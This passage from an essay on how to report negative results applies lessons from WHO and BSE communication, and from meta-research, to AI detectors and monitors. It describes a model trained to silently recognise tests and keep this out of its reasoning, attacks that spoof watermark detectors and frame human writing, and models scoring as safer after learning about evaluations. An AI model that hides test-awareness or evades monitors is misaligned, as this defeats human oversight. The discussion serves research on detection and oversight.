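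The headlines left that out. The Washington Times quotes one from NPR, "'No Evidence' Yet That Recovered COVID-19 Patients Are Immune, WHO Says", and one from Bloomberg, "WHO Warns That You May Catch Coronavirus More Than Once". The day after the brief, WHO acknowledged that its tweets about the brief had caused concern and clarified that it expected most infected people to develop an antibody response that would give "some level of protection", though it didn't yet know how much or for how long. It also took down the original tweets. The virologist Jeremy Rossman told the Science Media Centre that they had seemed to imply that people don't become immune.

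Brown and de Barra (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication*, point out that the original sentence could mean either that scientists had looked for immunity and failed to find it, in which case there probably is none, or that they had not looked yet. Brown and de Barra argue that this ambiguity let WHO suggest a pessimistic view without making a prediction.

Under Bayes' rule, a search that nobody has carried out shouldn't change anyone's estimate, because it has no power. WHO's own estimate was that most people would gain some protection. The correction worked because it gave that estimate and then stated what was unknown. WHO could also have led with the brief's statement that there was not enough evidence to guarantee the accuracy of an immunity passport, which was what governments needed to know.

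British officials had made a similar mistake with BSE, or mad cow disease. *The Use of "No Evidence" Statements in Public Health* (Cummings, 2015) describes how they repeatedly said there was no evidence that people could catch it. The statement was true when the disease appeared in cattle in 1986. But diseases of this type can take decades to cause symptoms, so human cases would not have appeared yet even if people were already infected. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had spread to humans. The widespread dismay suggests many people had taken "no evidence" as reassurance.

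Cummings argues that "no evidence" supports a negative conclusion when researchers have searched exhaustively and the relevant knowledge is essentially complete. For example, after a 15-year study in France and a review of the world literature, researchers concluded in 1987 that people can't catch scrapie, a sheep disease related to BSE. Later risk assessments of BSE relied on this conclusion, but BSE turned out to behave differently. A well-supported negative result about one disease, or one AI model, can still mislead people who apply it to another.

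"There is no evidence that this model deceives users" has the same ambiguity. A company could write it after thousands of careful tests or after none. One commenter in *Zvi's Law of No Evidence*, an online discussion of the phrase "no evidence", argues that the phrase is not vague, because the right conclusion sometimes depends on context, such as how hard people have looked. That is correct, but readers can't draw the right conclusion unless the report includes that context.

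Researchers make this mistake too. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* (Murphy, Merz and colleagues, 2025) examined 599 articles from ten psychology journals, all of which discussed a statistically nonsignificant result. It estimates that 76% to 85% of such articles interpreted the result as a sign of no effect, and that only 4% to 8% explicitly discussed the possibility that the study had missed a real effect. The paper used a strict standard that counted phrases such as "the groups were similar" as misinterpretations. Even so, it estimates that 54% to 62% explicitly claimed there was no effect in the whole population.

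Plainer wording may help readers, but the evidence is mixed. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* (2025) reports two randomised trials that used a summary of research on whether wearing glasses reduces the risk of catching COVID-19. In the US trial, readers' odds of recognising that not enough was known were about 3.9 times as high when the summary stated plainly whether the evidence was sufficient. In the Norwegian trial, the odds ratio was 1.0, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.46 to 2.29, so the wording could have roughly halved or doubled the odds. *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public* (2020) found no significant difference between several ways of describing how uncertain a treatment's benefits were.

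### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Researchers may worry that readers will trust them less if they admit how uncertain a result is. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2020) reports four online experiments that tested this with 4,249 people. In the first, participants read an estimate of UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only the estimate, while others also saw a numerical range or a sentence explaining that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

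Average trust in the number was 4.5 out of 7 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the verbal statement. Across the four experiments, a range lowered trust by 0.15 standard deviations and a verbal statement by 0.55. The researchers then tested a range in a live BBC News article about unemployment. The 1,531 readers who took the survey found the figure less certain when it came with a range, but their trust in it did not change significantly.

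A larger study during the pandemic found much the same. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" slightly reduced trust in the number but had no detectable effect on trust in the people who produced it. A vague statement that the percentage was uncertain reduced trust in both.

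These experiments suggest that writing "the AUROC was 0.52, and could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.58" will reduce readers' trust in a researcher less than writing "these results are somewhat uncertain". The range also gives readers much more information. But none of the experiments was about failed detectors, and a reader can trust a range without understanding it.

### A reporting form

A short reporting form can prevent most of these problems. The table shows how it might look for an experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, who trained a model to mark its answer with a sign when it believed it was being tested. Three families of methods failed to reliably reveal when the model had silently recognised a test.

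| What to report | Entry for this experiment |
|---|---|
| What the researchers sought | A way to predict the sign from the model's activations before it appeared |
| Which systems they studied | One model organism, based on Qwen3.5-27B, and four sets of prompts |
| What access they had | All of the model's activations, but no method could learn from the signs |
| The smallest signal they could find | This differs between sets of prompts. On the Triggers set, the best version of one method had a confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.58, so its true AUROC there is unlikely to be much above 0.58 |
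| The positive control | Partial. The sign responded strongly to statements about whether the model was being tested, so there was something to predict. A probe trained on the signs could show whether the activations contained enough information |
| The adversary they assumed | None. Training taught the model not to mention tests in its reasoning, but not to hide from these methods |
| The strength of the claim | No method that they tried was reliable across all four sets |
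| What would overturn it | A method that predicts the signs accurately on all four sets, and on new ones, without having learned from them |

Researchers often don't state the smallest signal that would matter to them or the smallest they could have found. Murphy and colleagues report that none of the 599 articles they examined specified the smallest effect of interest.

The entry about the adversary matters because failing under easy conditions counts more against a method than failing against a model that is trying to evade detection.

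For a proof, researchers should list the assumptions in place of the smallest signal and the positive control, which don't apply. For the 2023 theorem about AI text, they would write that the limit covers every possible detector and that its severity depends on an unknown difference between human and AI writing. They would also write that the limit applies to a fixed amount of text, and that a detector can do better with more text from the same source. Someone who read those entries would be much less likely to conclude that detection is impossible.

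### One finding in three versions

Someone could summarise the experiment on silent evaluation awareness in any of these ways:

- *Overstated:* "Researchers have shown that nobody can tell whether an AI model secretly knows it is being tested."
- *Understated:* "Early attempts to detect silent evaluation awareness in one model had mixed results, and more research is needed."
- *Accurate:* "Three families of methods that read a model's activations could not reliably predict when one specially trained model had silently recognised a test. The best had a median AUROC of 0.717 across four sets of prompts, where 0.5 is guessing, even though the model was not trained to hide from them. Other methods may work better. Until a method has proved reliable on a given model and type of task, its failure to find awareness there is weak evidence that the model hasn't recognised a test."

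The overstated version turns the failure of some methods on one model into a claim about all methods and all models. A company that believed that claim might stop funding better tools.

Every part of the understated version is true, but it leaves out the most useful information, which is how often the methods failed and how easy the conditions were. A developer who read only "mixed results" could therefore continue to treat a low probe score as reassuring.

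A fourth version would repeat WHO's mistake: "Researchers found no evidence that the model knew it was being tested." The sign shows that the model often did treat prompts as tests. The detectors failed, and this wording would present their failure as reassuring evidence about the model.

A full statement of a negative result is too long for a headline, so researchers should also write a short, accurate version themselves. For example, "Three methods fail to reliably reveal when an AI model recognises a test" is only slightly longer than a claim that detection is impossible, and it would remain true if a fourth method succeeded.

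### Do failed detectors get published?

Careful reporting helps only if the study is published. Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022) tested whether economists judge studies less favourably when they find no significant effect, in *The Null Result Penalty*. They recruited 480 researchers from leading economics departments and showed each one descriptions of four studies. For each study, they randomly chose whether the main result was close to zero or large and statistically significant, but kept the sample size and precision the same.

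One description covered a programme that gave $8,000 to students from low-income families. In one version, the programme raised the share who completed a degree by 6.6 percentage points, and in the other by 1.1. The standard error was 2.9 in both, so the 95% confidence intervals were about 0.9 to 12.3 and −4.6 to 6.8 respectively. These intervals are equally wide, so both versions estimate the effect equally precisely.

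The economists nevertheless thought studies without a significant effect were 14.1 percentage points less likely to be published, a reduction of about a quarter. They also rated these studies as lower in quality and importance. The difference was similar among PhD students and journal editors. In a second experiment, 95 graduate students and early-career researchers rated the results close to zero as much less precise, although they could see that the precision was the same.

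The penalty was 6.3 percentage points larger when experts had predicted a large effect. If the aim is to learn from failures, it should be smaller in that case, because a failure is especially informative when everyone expected the method to work. The penalty also appeared larger when the description gave a p-value instead of a standard error, but the confidence interval for that difference in perceived chances of publication included zero.

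These results come from a survey about hypothetical studies, which 3.4% of the invited economists completed. They measure expectations about publication, not editors' decisions, and they don't show how often AI researchers abandon a failed detector without publishing the result. But a similar penalty in AI research could distort the evidence considerably. Suppose 100 teams test detectors that don't work, and 5 get a promising result by luck. If all 5 publish but only one in five of the other 95 teams does, readers will see 5 successes and 19 failures, an apparent success rate of 21% instead of 5%.

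Publication bias can also make detectors look worse than they are. For someone trying to break a detector, the null result is a failed attack, which is less exciting than a successful one. If researchers publish only successful attacks, readers will underestimate how many detectors withstand attack. A count of published attacks is therefore poor evidence of how often attackers succeed.

Chopra and colleagues see promise in pre-results review, in which a journal decides whether to publish a study before anyone knows the results. This would suit research on detectors well, because reviewers could check the labels, the positive control and the tolerable error rates in advance, and researchers would have less reason to keep changing a detector until it appeared to work. It suits exploratory research less well, because researchers often don't know what they are looking for until they have seen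 some data.

### Should researchers publish a detector's weaknesses?

People disagree about whether publishing a detector's weaknesses does more to protect the public or to help people evade detection. Sadasivan and colleagues favor openness, arguing that detectors need not be foolproof but that people have to know the risks to avoid a "false sense of security". They also made their code public.

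A detector's hidden weaknesses can harm innocent people as well as let guilty ones escape. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that an attacker can make human writing look machine-made. They queried a watermarked model a million times to learn which words its watermark favoured after each of 181 common words, and used those words to compose text that the detector mistook for the model's. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.013, so it almost always ranked the fakes as more machine-like than genuine AI text.

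They also attacked a detector that stores everything a model writes and checks new text for close matches. After they had the model paraphrase 100 human-written passages, the detector classified all 100 originals as AI-generated because they matched the stored paraphrases. A malicious teacher could frame a student this way, and the student could defend themselves much more easily if the weakness were public.

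Openness about error rates is valuable for the same reason. In the Washington Post column, Feizi called on Turnitin to publish its full accuracy results and let independent researchers test its detector. The company had first advertised a false positive rate of less than 1%, then disclosed that the detector wrongly flagged 4% of individual sentences. It still claimed a rate below 1% for whole documents that it judged to be more than 20% AI-written, but gave no figure for the rest. A student accused because of a low score therefore could not find out how often such scores were wrong.

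The case for secrecy is that a detailed account of a weakness can teach people how to exploit it. Published code lets people without technical skills repeat an attack. Sadasivan and colleagues also suggested attacks that others might try in future, such as asking a model to write with a restricted set of words so that a watermark has fewer choices to work with. A developer may need months to fix the problem, and until then people who rely on the detector have less protection than before.

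The case for openness is stronger for AI text. Commercial humanizers were already on sale in 2023, and anyone can test their own text on a public detector, so determined evaders learn little from a research paper. Teachers and students learn much more, because they usually can't measure error rates themselves.

The balance is less clear for monitors inside AI companies. An outsider who wants to misuse a model can't easily test these monitors, so they would gain more from a description of what the monitors miss. Models could also learn from the description if it ended up in their training data. Deckenbach and colleagues found that information about evaluations can make models score as safer, which is some reason to take this possibility seriously.

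Companies could publish how often a monitor misses harmful actions, on what kinds of test and against what kind of adversary, while giving the working attack only to the developers and independent testers. They could publish the attack once the weakness is fixed, or after a set period if it isn't. Without a deadline, a company could cite security to hide an embarrassing failure indefinitely.
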